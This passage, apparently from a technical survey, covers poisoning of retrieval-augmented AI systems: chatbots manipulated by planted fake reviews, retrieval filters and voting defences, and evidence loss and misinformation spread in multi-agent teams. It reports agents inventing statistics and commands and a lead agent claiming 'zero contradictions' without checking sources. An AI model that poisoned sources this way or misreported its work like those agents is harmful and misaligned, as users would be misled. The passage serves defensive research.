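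The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *廣告變AI引用內容 陸官媒批GEO軟體投餵假資料* that the software published more than ten promotional articles, and that two hours later a chatbot recommended the tracker and gave advice on buying it. After the insider added 11 fake reviews over three days, two chatbots recommended the Apollo-9 and ranked it near the top. CCTV did not name the chatbots, as TechRepublic's *China Probe* notes, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on the same systems.

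The two-hour delay suggests that the chatbot found the articles through a web search, since developers do not retrain a large model that quickly. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology made a similar distinction in June in the 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily) article *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). He said that one must first ask whether false material reached a model during training or while it was gathering sources for an answer. He compared the result to giving the model a reference room that someone else has stocked.

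The demonstration shows that such an attack can work, but not how often it does. CCTV staged it, and no genuine pages about an Apollo-9 existed to compete with the fake ones, which made the task easier than changing an answer about a real product.

Chinese marketers sell the service as generative engine optimization, which means shaping web content so that chatbots mention a client. It also has legitimate uses, such as making accurate product information easier to find. Reporters for the Beijing Youth Daily found that the abusive trade had continued after the broadcast and that the publicity had made it better known. They list cases exposed earlier, including fake reviews that influenced purchases of coffee machines and invented experts presented as doctors at leading hospitals. By August, Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) was warning that the risk was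 growing sharply.

### Filters before the model reads anything

The cheapest defence may be to search in two ways at once. Thornton combined a vector score v with a BM25 keyword score b, after scaling both to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\alpha v+(1-\alpha)b$$

When vector and keyword scores are weighted equally (α = 0.5), a false document that scores 1.0 on vectors but 0.1 on keywords gets 0.55, while a genuine document that scores 0.8 on both gets 0.8. The attack in this experiment required a pair of documents to appear in the top five. This happened in 19 of 50 attempts against vector search alone and in none against the combined search. When Thornton tailored the documents to both scores, the success rate rose to 20–44%.

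The findings were less encouraging on a second corpus, drawn from Wikipedia, where both documents reached the results in all 25 attempts, whatever the mix of scores. Thornton counts these attempts as failures because the documents also turned up for unrelated questions, where a defender might notice them, but the documents did meet the retrieval condition. Sung and colleagues' false documents also got past a combined search. The method seems to stop little beyond documents prepared for vector similarity alone.

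Sung and colleagues tested a filter designed for false documents that match a question too well. Such a filter is a form of admission control, which decides what may enter the prompt after the search has ranked it. For each document d, it calculates what share of the question's words the document contains, with a higher weight w for rarer words:

$$C(q,d)=\frac{\sum_{t\in q\cap d} w_t}{\sum_{t\in q} w_t}$$

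The filter rejects any document that scores at or above a chosen cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.95, it removed every false document written with full knowledge of the question. Without any attack, the filter lowered the ranking score only slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved it on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus questions have only 2.5 usable words on average, so a genuine document can easily contain all of them. For the query "supply contract notice", the filter would probably reject clause 14.2 itself.

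An attacker with less information is harder to filter out. When the false documents used four words from the question, the 0.95 cut-off still let them into the top ten for 78.0% of SciFact questions. A cut-off of 0.40 reduced this to 5.3%, but the ranking score without an attack fell sharply to 0.082. Sung and colleagues found no cut-off that worked well on both collections. They also tried a reranker that favors variety among the results, but it did not change the number of affected questions.

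Filters that look for unnatural text have a different weakness in that they can miss false documents written fluently. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it is often very high for attacks that optimize individual tokens. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests, ordinary documents averaged 143, while one such attack reached 12,021. But their own attack, which paraphrases false documents in fluent language, scored 74 on one corpus and 53 on the other, so a filter that removed high-perplexity text would have removed genuine documents first.

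### RAGPart and RAGMask

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two filters that work on the embeddings. They rely on the observation that a fragment of a normal document usually has an embedding close to that of the whole document. If an attacker adds a small amount of text to make an unrelated document rank highly, the fragments without that text should not match the question.

RAGPart cuts each document into N fragments and embeds each fragment separately. It takes every group of k fragments, averages their vectors and runs one search per group with the averages. Five fragments in groups of three make ten groups, and so ten rankings. The final list contains the documents that appear most often across these rankings.

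Suppose that two of the five fragments are poisoned. One group contains neither of them, six contain one, and three contain both. If averaging dilutes a single poisoned fragment enough to make it harmless, only three of the ten rankings are compromised, and the majority is clean. The general condition for n poisoned fragments is

$$\binom{N}{k}-\binom{N-n}{k}-n\binom{N-n}{k-1}<\frac12\binom{N}{k}$$

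which here gives 10 − 1 − 6 = 3, less than 5. A simpler method would join the text of three fragments before embedding it. Because one poisoned fragment could then dominate the result, nine of the ten rankings would count as compromised.

The condition fails with three poisoned fragments, because seven of the ten groups then contain at least two of them. If one poisoned fragment can outweigh two clean ones, two poisoned fragments are enough to corrupt nine of the ten groups. The formula also assumes that all ten rankings would agree without an attack. It covers only one false document, and each additional one makes the condition stricter.

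RAGMask filters the shortlist of documents that a search returns. It hides one short segment of a document at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the question. If hiding a segment lowers the similarity by at least a set threshold δ, the filter deletes that segment. After checking every document, it reranks the shortlist. Suppose a document scores 0.90, hiding one phrase lowers the score to 0.60, and δ is 0.2. The filter deletes the phrase, and the document probably drops out of the results. A long genuine document with only one relevant sentence could lose that sentence in the same way.

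In tests on two corpora with four retrievers and four kinds of attack, both filters reduced how often the search returned false documents. RAGPart blocked slightly more attacks, while RAGMask preserved more of the useful results. A stricter version of RAGPart, which kept only documents found in all ten rankings, blocked more attacks but discarded too much genuine evidence to be practical.

RAGPart does most of its computation when it builds the index, but in this example it has to store and search ten vectors per document. RAGMask has to compute new embeddings for every search. With 20 documents of 400 tokens and segments of 20 tokens, it computes 400 embeddings before the agent reads anything, though embedding models are much smaller than the model that writes the answer.

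Neither filter can detect a plain false statement. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document that says the capital of France is Berlin. It is short, fluent and relevant to the question, and its embedding does not record whether it is true. The supplier's 90-day memo is the same kind of document, so the system needs a later check to catch it, such as a comparison with other documents or a warning in the agents' prompts.

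### Answering from each document separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues presented in 2024, makes that comparison by having the model answer the question once from each passage. Software then combines the answers by comparing their keywords or the model's probabilities for the next token. Because each passage has its own prompt, a false passage cannot change how the model reads a genuine one.

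A simple vote illustrates the principle. Suppose the company has quoted the new notice period in several letters and reports, and a search returns ten passages. Five clean passages give 60 days, three corrupt ones give 90, and the model abstains on the two that don't mention the period. The correct answer wins 5 to 3, but small changes can reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Votes for 60 days | Votes for 90 days | Result |
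|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 60 days |
| Corrupt passages replace the two that abstain | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| A corrupt passage replaces one that supports 60 days | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Corrupt passages replace two that support 60 days | 3 | 5 | 90 days |
| The model finds no answer in two of the five clean passages | 3 | 3 | Tie |

The last row matters even when the attacker does nothing more. If the model finds the answer in each clean passage with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, and otherwise abstains, at least four of the five have to succeed for the truth to win outright:

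$$0.8^5+5\times0.8^4\times0.2\approx0.74$$

So a vote that looks safe on paper would fail to produce a clear win about a quarter of the time.

Pathmanathan and colleagues criticize RobustRAG for assuming that each genuine document can answer the question alone and that the search returns enough of them. They also object that it needs a separate model call for each document. Ten calls may be acceptable for one question, but an agent that searches twenty times would need 200.

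### ReliabilityRAG and its guarantee

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, keep the separate answers but use them only to select documents. The model first answers from each passage, and the system removes passages that yield "I don't know". A second model compares every pair of answers and marks any contradictions. The system then looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other, choosing the set with the higher-ranked passages if there is a tie. The first model then writes the final answer from all the passages in that set together.

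In the example, the two abstaining passages drop out first. Each of the five clean answers contradicts each of the three corrupt ones, which makes 15 contradictions. The largest consistent set is the five clean passages, so the final prompt contains no false document.

Shen and colleagues prove two results about this method. If the contradiction detector never makes a mistake, the method selects exactly the clean documents as long as fewer than half of all documents are corrupt. Three in ten is within that limit. For an imperfect detector, they allow at most one corrupt document in five, so the example falls outside the guarantee. With m clean documents, the detector must also keep two error rates low. It may wrongly report a contradiction between clean answers at a rate of at most ε₁, and miss one between a clean and a corrupt answer at a rate of at most ε₂, where

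$$\varepsilon_1<\frac{\mu}{m}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\varepsilon_2<\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

Here e is about 2.718, and μ and δ are small constants, with μ below one half and δ between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the chance that a corrupt document gets into the selected set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows.

The theorem holds only if the detector makes few errors. With eight clean documents, two corrupt ones and μ close to one half, the detector may raise false alarms in at most 6% of comparisons and miss at most 14% of real contradictions. The detector that Shen and colleagues used has an error rate of about 9% on a standard test and 30% on a deliberately hard one. These rates are not directly comparable with the limits, because the tests also include other kinds of judgments, but they leave no obvious margin. The proof also requires many documents,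 and the permitted rate of false alarms falls as their number rises, to about 0.6% with 80 clean documents. For ordinary searches, the experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

Shen and colleagues placed a corrupt passage at a chosen rank among ten results, so they did not test whether an attacker could get it to that rank. The main tests used prompt injection, in which the passage contains instructions to the model instead of a false statement. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements. The table shows the percentage of questions in one set that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly.

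| Method | No attack | Corrupt passage ranked first | Corrupt passage ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 |

RobustRAG protected the answers but lowered scores by about six points when there was no attack. The drop was larger for written biographies, where its quality score fell from 81.0 to 61.2 because keywords preserve little of a long text. ReliabilityRAG scored 80.1 on the same task because its final answer still draws on whole documents.

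For longer lists of results, ReliabilityRAG draws small random samples that favor higher-ranked passages. In the tests with 50 passages, it drew 20 samples of two passages each, and each rank had a 10% lower weight than the one above. The first passage therefore appears in about 19% of samples and the last in about 0.1%. On one question set, Mistral-7B's accuracy stayed at 72% with a corrupt passage in last place but fell to 54% with one in first place.

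This design assumes that attackers can't easily reach high ranks. Shen and colleagues justify that by citing the decades web search companies have spent fighting spam. A company's document store has no such protection, and Sung and colleagues' false documents easily reached the top ten in plain retrievers. The Apollo-9 tracker was a worse case because all the pages about it were fake, so comparing them would have shown no disagreement.

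The same methods can discard true evidence that is in the minority. Suppose the search in the original notice-period example returned three copies of the 2021 contract along with the amendment, and the model read each document separately. Each copy of the contract supports 30 days. The amendment does not mention notice, so the model would probably answer from it that it doesn't know. ReliabilityRAG would then remove the amendment before counting, and the team would answer "30 days" based on three genuine documents that agree.

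## What is lost when evidence passes from agent to agent

Even if the search returns both clause 14.2 and the amendment to the researcher agent, the manager can still get a wrong answer, because the orchestrator writes it from the researcher's note, not from the two documents. Agents usually rewrite evidence when they pass it on, and each rewrite can lose information.

### Four losses in the notice-period example

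Summarising can remove the one detail that matters. A searcher might condense the amendment to "The parties amended clause 14.2 in 2024." That is true but omits the new figure, so the orchestrator has only the 30 from the contract. Repeated summarising makes such losses more likely. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models on chains of handoffs, and all six lost knowledge. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries and disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the full record. Those agents were passing on things they had worked out themselves, so the loss may be larger or smaller for facts copied from documents.

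Merging sources can separate a fact from the document it came from. If the search also returned another supplier's contract with 15 days' notice, the researcher might summarize both in one line: "The supply contracts allow termination on 15 to 60 days' notice." The orchestrator would then have to guess which notice period applies to which supplier.

A note can give the right number and still mislead the manager if it drops a qualification. Clause 14.2 requires written notice, but if the note mentions only "60 days' notice", the manager may phone the supplier and assume the 60 days have begun. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines a similar loss with safety findings that should block an action. A handoff can preserve the subject of a finding but drop the restriction it places on the next agent.

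Summaries can also gain conditions, such as a rule that the legal department must approve the notice. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) found that 1.2% of one open-weight model's summaries and 2.4% of another's contained restrictions with no basis in the record. A planned test found no significant effect on what the next agent did. In development tests, Chu reduced the rate from 5.0% to 1.8% by replacing the vague prompt line "Some actions need approval" with one explaining where requirements come from.

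Detaching a citation can make a right answer look wrong. If the orchestrator correctly writes "60 days" but cites only the 2021 contract, a lawyer who opens clause 14.2 will find "30 days" and may change the answer to match.

Information can also get lost on its way to the researcher. The manager may have mentioned that the contract changed in 2024, but that detail reaches the researcher only if the orchestrator includes it in the assignment. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, measured a similar loss by checking the orchestrator's messages to its coding agent for required field names. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a required name but did not pass it on. The true rate may be higher, because names that arrived too late were counted as coding errors.

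### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Developers usually score a cited report by its citation recall, which is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources they cite. A low score reveals a problem but not which agent caused it. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tested each agent separately, comparing its output with the text it received. Their test assumes that this input is true and correctly cited. The agent has to stay faithful to it, use only the parts that have citations, and carry those citations forward.

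GPT-5 mini applies the test to one sentence at a time. It first copies every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If these passages together do not fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination. Otherwise, the model checks again using only the passages that have citations. If those do not fully support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.

The model then checks the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the sentence is an uncited output. If there are some, the model keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence and checks again whether they support it. If they don't, the sentence has insufficient citations. The test stops at the first failure, so a sentence with several faults gets only one label.

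| Error type | What the orchestrator receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "60 days", citing the contract and the amendment | "60 days, or 90 for large orders", citing both |
| Uncited input reliance | "60 days", with no citation | "60 days", citing the contract |
| Uncited output | "60 days", citing both documents | "60 days", with no citation |
| Insufficient citations | "60 days", citing both documents | "60 days", citing only the contract |

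In this table, only the rule about large orders is false. The other three answers are right but hard to check. Even a hallucination can be true under this definition. For example, AI-Q's orchestrator added details about Japanese consumers and food safety that its inputs did not support, but the article it cited discusses some of them.

### Error rates in three research systems

Hirsch and colleagues ran AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the top three open-source systems on the DeepResearch Bench benchmark, on 20 of its research tasks. They sampled up to ten sentences per agent from each task.

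To check the automatic labels, graduate students labeled 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The automatic label matched the students' final label for 76% of the sentences. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62 between the method and the students and 0.71 between the students. The labels are good enough to show large differences between agents, but about one in four may be wrong. With only 50 sentences, the 76% is uncertain by about plus or minus 12 percentage points, and the check did not cover the other two systems.

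| System | Agent and output | Items tested | Share with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, excerpts from single pages | 189 | 3.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries across pages | 192 | 62.0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 200 | 70.8% |
| AI-Q | Planner | 121 | 22.0% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 193 | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, excerpts from single pages | 110 | 6.4% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of single pages | 110 | 0.9% |
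| MS-Agent | Researcher | 170 | 46.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter, which drafts the chapters | 190 | 61.6% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 183 | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of single pages | 154 | 14.9% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 200 | 50.0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 176 | 92.5% |

AI-Q's search service bases each summary on the top three results. These summaries had mistakes in 62.0% of cases, compared with 3.8% for its single-page excerpts. Part of this gap comes from the test, because a copied excerpt can fail only by leaving out necessary context.

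The single-page summaries in the other two systems are a fairer comparison because a model also writes them. Their error rates were 0.9% and 14.9%, still far below 62.0%. Combining several pages therefore seems much riskier than condensing one, although some of the difference may be due to different models writing the summaries.

The strength of the model probably also matters. AI-Q used a small open model as its researcher and the stronger GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator. Hallucinations made up 79% of the researcher's mistakes and 31% of the orchestrator's, or roughly 56% and 10% of all the sentences tested. TrajectoryKit used the same small model in every role, and most of the mistakes in each role were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues did not swap models between roles, so they could not separate the model's effect from the role's.

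### Why most of AI-Q's errors arose at the orchestrator

Many of an agent's mistakes never reach the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors backwards from the final reports. For each sentence without adequate support, they first tested whether the orchestrator had handled its input correctly. If it had, they followed the supporting passages back to the agent that had written them and repeated the test there. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

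In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors arose at the orchestrator, 14.8% at the researcher and 0.4% at the searcher. The orchestrator accounted for most of the errors, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often, because the orchestrator writes the final report. Its mistakes go straight to the reader, while it may never use many of the researcher's sentences.

The tracing method also works backward and stops at the first faulty agent it finds. If the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The 84.7% therefore measures how often the last agent made a mistake, and earlier agents may also have made mistakes in the same sentences.

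About 70% of the errors at AI-Q's orchestrator concerned citations, and the rest were hallucinations. In one case, a researcher's note cited Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter, and the orchestrator paraphrased the note but left out the citation. MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited internal notes by codes that mean nothing to a reader.

In TrajectoryKit, by contrast, all of the traced errors arose at the orchestrator, and 95% were hallucinations, often precise statistics attributed to sources that did not contain them. Its reports still scored about as well for overall quality as MS-Agent's, so a quality score can fail to reflect these errors.

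### Two changes to AI-Q

Hirsch and colleagues then made two separate changes to AI-Q and tested each on 50 tasks. One change replaced the researchers' notes with the raw excerpts from the pages they cited. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's prompt telling it not to use information without citations. The table also shows citation precision, the share of citations that are appropriate. The figures after ± are standard errors.

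| Version | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Excerpts in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Instruction on citations | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five percentage points without a clear loss of quality. These gains are not much larger than the standard errors, so some of the difference could be chance, although Hirsch and colleagues call the gains substantial. The evidence that using excerpts improves precision is stronger.

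In the notice-period case, excerpts would let the orchestrator read the amendment's wording directly. The orchestrator, rather than the researcher, would then have to work out that the 60 replaces the 30 in clause 14.2.

The instruction mainly reduced uncited output, which fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. Citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%, so other citation errors made up a larger share than before. The researcher's share of the errors in the final reports rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, but it could have risen because the orchestrator made fewer mistakes, even if the researcher did no worse.

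### Counting communication failures

The best-known scheme for classifying failures in multi-agent systems is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), its first version covered 150 tasks in five software frameworks. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a later dataset of more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks. Both papers list 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of results.

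The two MAST failure types closest to evidence loss are withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. Their frequency depends heavily on the system. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports rates of 0.8% for withholding and 1.9% for ignored input in runs of its own agents. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) used MAST's original judging prompt on conversations between small models and found withholding in 18.5% of them. Training the models to collaborate left that rate almost unchanged at 18.7%, though the trained models ignored their teammates less often. MAST's percentages have changed between revisions, which is why *Maat* (2026) leaves out the frequencies of individual types.

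Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, counted evidence failures in more detail. They ran 7,300 debates on subjects such as medicine, finance, ethics and coding. In a debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Of the 3,543 debates that ended with a wrong answer, 3,211 lasted more than one round, and these 3,211 are the denominator in the table below. A debate can have several labels, so the rows overlap.

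| Failure | Debates | Share of 3,211 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents did not find the evidence or linked it to the wrong item | 715 | 22.3% |
| Weak, invented or unsupported evidence | 567 | 17.7% |
| Agents ignored available evidence or did not share it | 300 | 9.3% |
| Poor sharing of other relevant information | 29 | 0.9% |
| Agents misread the evidence | 14 | 0.4% |

Language models assigned most of these labels. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each debate and proposed descriptions of what had gone wrong, with supporting evidence. Models then sorted these descriptions into categories, some of which the researchers edited by hand. Three people also labelled 200 of the debates. The automatic labels scored 0.84 against the labels these people agreed on, where 1 is a perfect match and missing or extra labels lower the score. That is good overall, but it is weak evidence of accuracy in a category with only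 14 cases.

Pitre and colleagues found evidence or tool errors in 39% of 500 debates that ended correctly and 38% of those that failed, so the counts do not show what caused the wrong answers. The groups differed more in recovery, with agents keeping to a wrong interpretation after a correction in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones. Because the two groups were labeled with different prompts, small differences between them mean little, but the difference in recovery is large.

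Agents can often recover from a mistake about the evidence, but they do much worse with no evidence to consult. On two sets of questions that require several facts, giving the agents retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%.

Sometimes an agent reports evidence as missing when another agent has it. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents with private files worked for different people or organizations. In an antitrust case, the final document described an expert report as "not provided". Another agent had the report, but nobody had asked for it. Shekkizhar and colleagues labeled the runs using automated tagging and human checks, but they give no rates for this type of failure or their other 19.

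### How a faithful handoff carries a false claim

A false claim can pass through several agents that all do their work correctly. In one AI-Q run, the search service's summary included a commitment by the US Space Force to share tracking data through joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned it. The researcher repeated the claim and attached the addresses that came with it. The orchestrator then summarised the researcher's note and kept the citations, so the reader received a false statement with links to real articles. Both agents passed the local test because each was faithful to its input.

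Rewriting can also make an invented claim harder to recognize. In another run, the researcher made up a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on a Google service, including commands that do not appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague remark about scheduled limits. An engineer could have tried the commands and seen them fail, but the orchestrator's version left them out.

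Tracing does not help if the original document is false, as the 90-day memo is. A sentence in which the team cites the memo counts as supported under citation recall, so Hirsch and colleagues' method would not begin a trace.

An agent could catch some of these errors by reopening the source, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent did so to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" based on another agent's quotations, without opening any of the pages. This failure to check is separate from the question of whether the other agent's wording makes a false claim more persuasive.

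Missing evidence often goes unnoticed at first. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged messages between agents. When they removed required evidence but left the message readable, 76.2% of the resulting failures with complete records gave no immediate sign of trouble. When the message carrying the evidence never arrived, every failure gave an immediate sign. Their strict definition of failure can include a correct answer that lacks the required evidence.

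Zhou and colleagues also tested ways to recover. Sending another copy of corrupted evidence repeated the error, while fetching the information again could correct it. In one test with a single chain of agents, checks combined with a fresh fetch raised successful runs from 0 of 18 to all 18. When the same fault also affected the newly fetched evidence, all 18 runs failed.

In the notice-period case, asking the researcher to resend a note that says "30 days" would produce the same number again. The orchestrator would have to open the amendment, which is easier if the system keeps a record of the passage behind each claim.

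## How one agent's false document affects the others

In localized exposure, only one agent receives the faulty information directly. For example, a search might return the supplier's false 90-day memo to just one researcher agent on a team. The other agents might then correct that agent, outvote it or start repeating its claim.

Two experiments from 2026 tested how one agent's false document affects other agents, and their results at first seem to conflict on how persuasive a false claim is. In both main experiments, the experimenters wrote the false text into the agents' inputs instead of running a live retriever, so the results don't show how often a search would return such a document.

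### Debates with misinformed agents

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams in which no agent intends to deceive. They first built MINT, a dataset of 10,278 misleading passages for 1,142 questions from three existing tests. The questions in ETHICS are about whether most people would find an action acceptable, those in WinoGrande are about which of two words fits a gap in a sentence, and those in Complex Web Questions are about facts. The researchers used Llama 3.3 to write a false fact for each question and then rewrite it in eight styles, such as rumor, satire and propaganda.

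The passages mislead without directly stating the wrong answer. For example, one question asks which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855 (Cambodia). The false passage mentions a cultural exchange program between Vietnam and the country with code 856, and claims that travelers often confuse the two countries' codes.

Two other language models checked the passages, and many failed, so the main debates used only the plain false facts that passed. That left 114 questions from ETHICS, 183 from WinoGrande and 98 from Complex Web Questions. These passages were unusually harmful. On ETHICS and WinoGrande, they lowered a single agent's accuracy three to seven times as much as passages that failed the check. But when Becker and colleagues had two more models write passages, Llama 3.3's were the least harmful of the three sets.

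Each debate had three agents running on the same open-weight model (Llama 3.3, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B). The agents spoke in a fixed order and could read the messages from the previous two turns. A misinformed agent's prompt presented the passage as information the agent had, with no hint that it might be false. The agents voted after three turns, and a tie led to another turn, up to a limit of five.

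### Why debate did no better than a vote

GPT-OSS answered 32.1% of the ETHICS questions correctly when it worked alone with the false passage in its prompt. When three GPT-OSS agents debated and only one had been given the passage, they answered 73.1% correctly. Debate may not explain the higher accuracy, because the two agents that were not given the passage might have outvoted the third without any discussion.

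To separate the two effects, Becker and colleagues asked the same model each question three times, independently, and took a majority vote. They gave the false passage to as many of these samples as there were misinformed agents in the debate. The table shows the percentage of ETHICS questions answered correctly.

| Number misinformed | Llama 3.3, debate | Llama 3.3, samples | GLM-4.7, debate | GLM-4.7, samples | GPT-OSS, debate | GPT-OSS, samples |
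|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 90.4 | 89.5 | 87.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 86.8 |
| 1 of 3 | 80.7 | 87.7 | 77.8 | 85.1 | 73.1 | 84.8 |
| 2 of 3 | 56.1 | 35.1 | 59.6 | 38.6 | 52.6 | 38.6 |
| 3 of 3 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 44.2 | 20.2 | 43.0 | 30.1 |

With one misinformed agent, debate did 7 to 12 percentage points worse than the independent samples. Across all three tests, debate ranged from 12 points worse to 1 point better, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the samples.

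Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the protection. Let p be the chance that an uninformed sample is right and r the chance that a misinformed one is. If one of three samples is misinformed, the majority is right when both uninformed samples are right, or when one of them is right and the misinformed sample agrees with it:

$$P(\text{majority right})=p^2+2p(1-p)r$$

For GPT-OSS on ETHICS, p was 0.863 and r was 0.321, so the formula gives 0.82, compared with a measured 0.848. A small gap is expected because the formula treats the samples as independent and every question as equally hard. Becker and colleagues call this effect dilution because the correct answers outnumber the false one.

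Discussion made things worse because agents changed their answers in both directions. In the ETHICS debates, the share of misinformed agents giving the wrong answer fell from 53–64% in the first turn to 31–47% in the third, while the share of uninformed agents doing so rose from 16% to 26–31%. Correcting the misinformed agent gains little if the other two agents would have outvoted it anyway, but each of those two that switches to the wrong answer puts the correct majority at risk.

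The comparison shifts toward debate when most of the agents are misinformed, because the wrong answer would then usually win a vote without discussion. With two misinformed agents, debate beat the samples in seven of the nine combinations of model and test. With three, it did so in all except Llama 3.3 on WinoGrande. But when every agent was given errors, debate still scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had never seen the passage.

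### Persuasion and speaking order

Becker and colleagues also measured how often an uninformed agent switched to another agent's answer. They took every case in which the two disagreed in the first turn and checked whether the uninformed agent gave the other agent's answer in the second.

| Test | Adopted a misinformed agent's answer | Adopted an uninformed agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 20–25% | 48–50% |
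| WinoGrande | 18–28% | 44–71% |
| Complex Web Questions | 10–32% | 26–39% |

Misinformed agents were less persuasive than other dissenters, although the difference between the second and third turns was too small to distinguish from chance. They spread errors mainly because they disagreed more often. For example, a misinformed agent that disagrees with a colleague in 50 of 100 debates and wins 22% of those disagreements would change 11 answers. An uninformed agent that disagrees in 15 debates and wins 49% of them would change about seven.

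The table may exaggerate the gap in persuasiveness. On a question with two options, if the two uninformed agents disagree, the misinformed agent must side with one of them. A dissenting uninformed agent therefore often has an ally, while a misinformed agent usually argues alone against two colleagues. Holding a document seems to have given an agent no special authority. In a further test, one agent received a true and relevant passage instead of a false one, and its colleagues adopted its answer about as often as any other dissenter's.

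Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often the later it spoke, in 0 to 17% of cases when it spoke first, 8 to 33% when it spoke second and 24 to 62% when it spoke last. This is probably because each prompt shows the latest draft as the "current solution" and asks the agent to improve it. In an older set of runs, the misinformed agent always spoke last, which largely explains why its answer appeared 60 points more persuasive than an uninformed agent's on factual questions with Llama 3.3.

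Speaking order matters even more if the last speaker also decides. Becker and colleagues compared voting with a rule they call consensus, which takes the last speaker's final answer as the team's. With one misinformed agent, voting was 6 to 13 points more accurate on ETHICS for all three models and on WinoGrande for GPT-OSS. When all three agents were misinformed, consensus matched voting or beat it by up to 9 points, because the last speaker had read the whole exchange.

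Groups of five agents also debated WinoGrande questions. Depending on the model and the decision rule, accuracy was 75 to 87% when no agents were misinformed and 37 to 58% when all five were. Consensus did at least as well as voting in nearly all of these debates, partly because GLM-4.7 sometimes gave a final answer that the software could not read, so its vote was not counted. Only 10 to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one. The uninformed majority usually won by outvoting them.

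In the research systems described earlier, the orchestrator writes the final report alone, which is closer to consensus than to voting. If the orchestrator is the agent that read the 90-day memo, the other agents cannot outvote it.

### A warning and a verifier

The simplest remedy was to add a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that extra information given to participants might be unreliable and should be checked against the task and the agent's own knowledge. When all three agents had the false passage, this warning clearly raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When only one agent had the passage, the warning helped only on WinoGrande and, for GPT-OSS, on ETHICS, with gains of 6 to 10 points. Elsewhere, the two agents without the passage already won most votes.

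When the passage was true or absent, accuracy changed by −6 to +3 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Becker and colleagues conclude that developers can add the sentence without knowing whether the information is reliable. But each test had at most 183 questions, so they could have missed a small drop in accuracy.

The agents could also check these passages against what they had learned in training. But training would not teach a model the notice period in a private contract, so the same warning could lead an agent to doubt the real amendment as much as the false memo.

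A verifier agent read the finished discussion, listed each claim that the question did not support, and noted whether the claim seemed plausible. The agents received this list before giving their final answers and voting. It changed 2 to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on ETHICS it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama 3.3 and 8 for GLM-4.7. Becker and colleagues point out that the list arrived after the agents had stated their solutions, and suggest that a remedy has to be introduced during the discussion.

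### One deceptive witness among five

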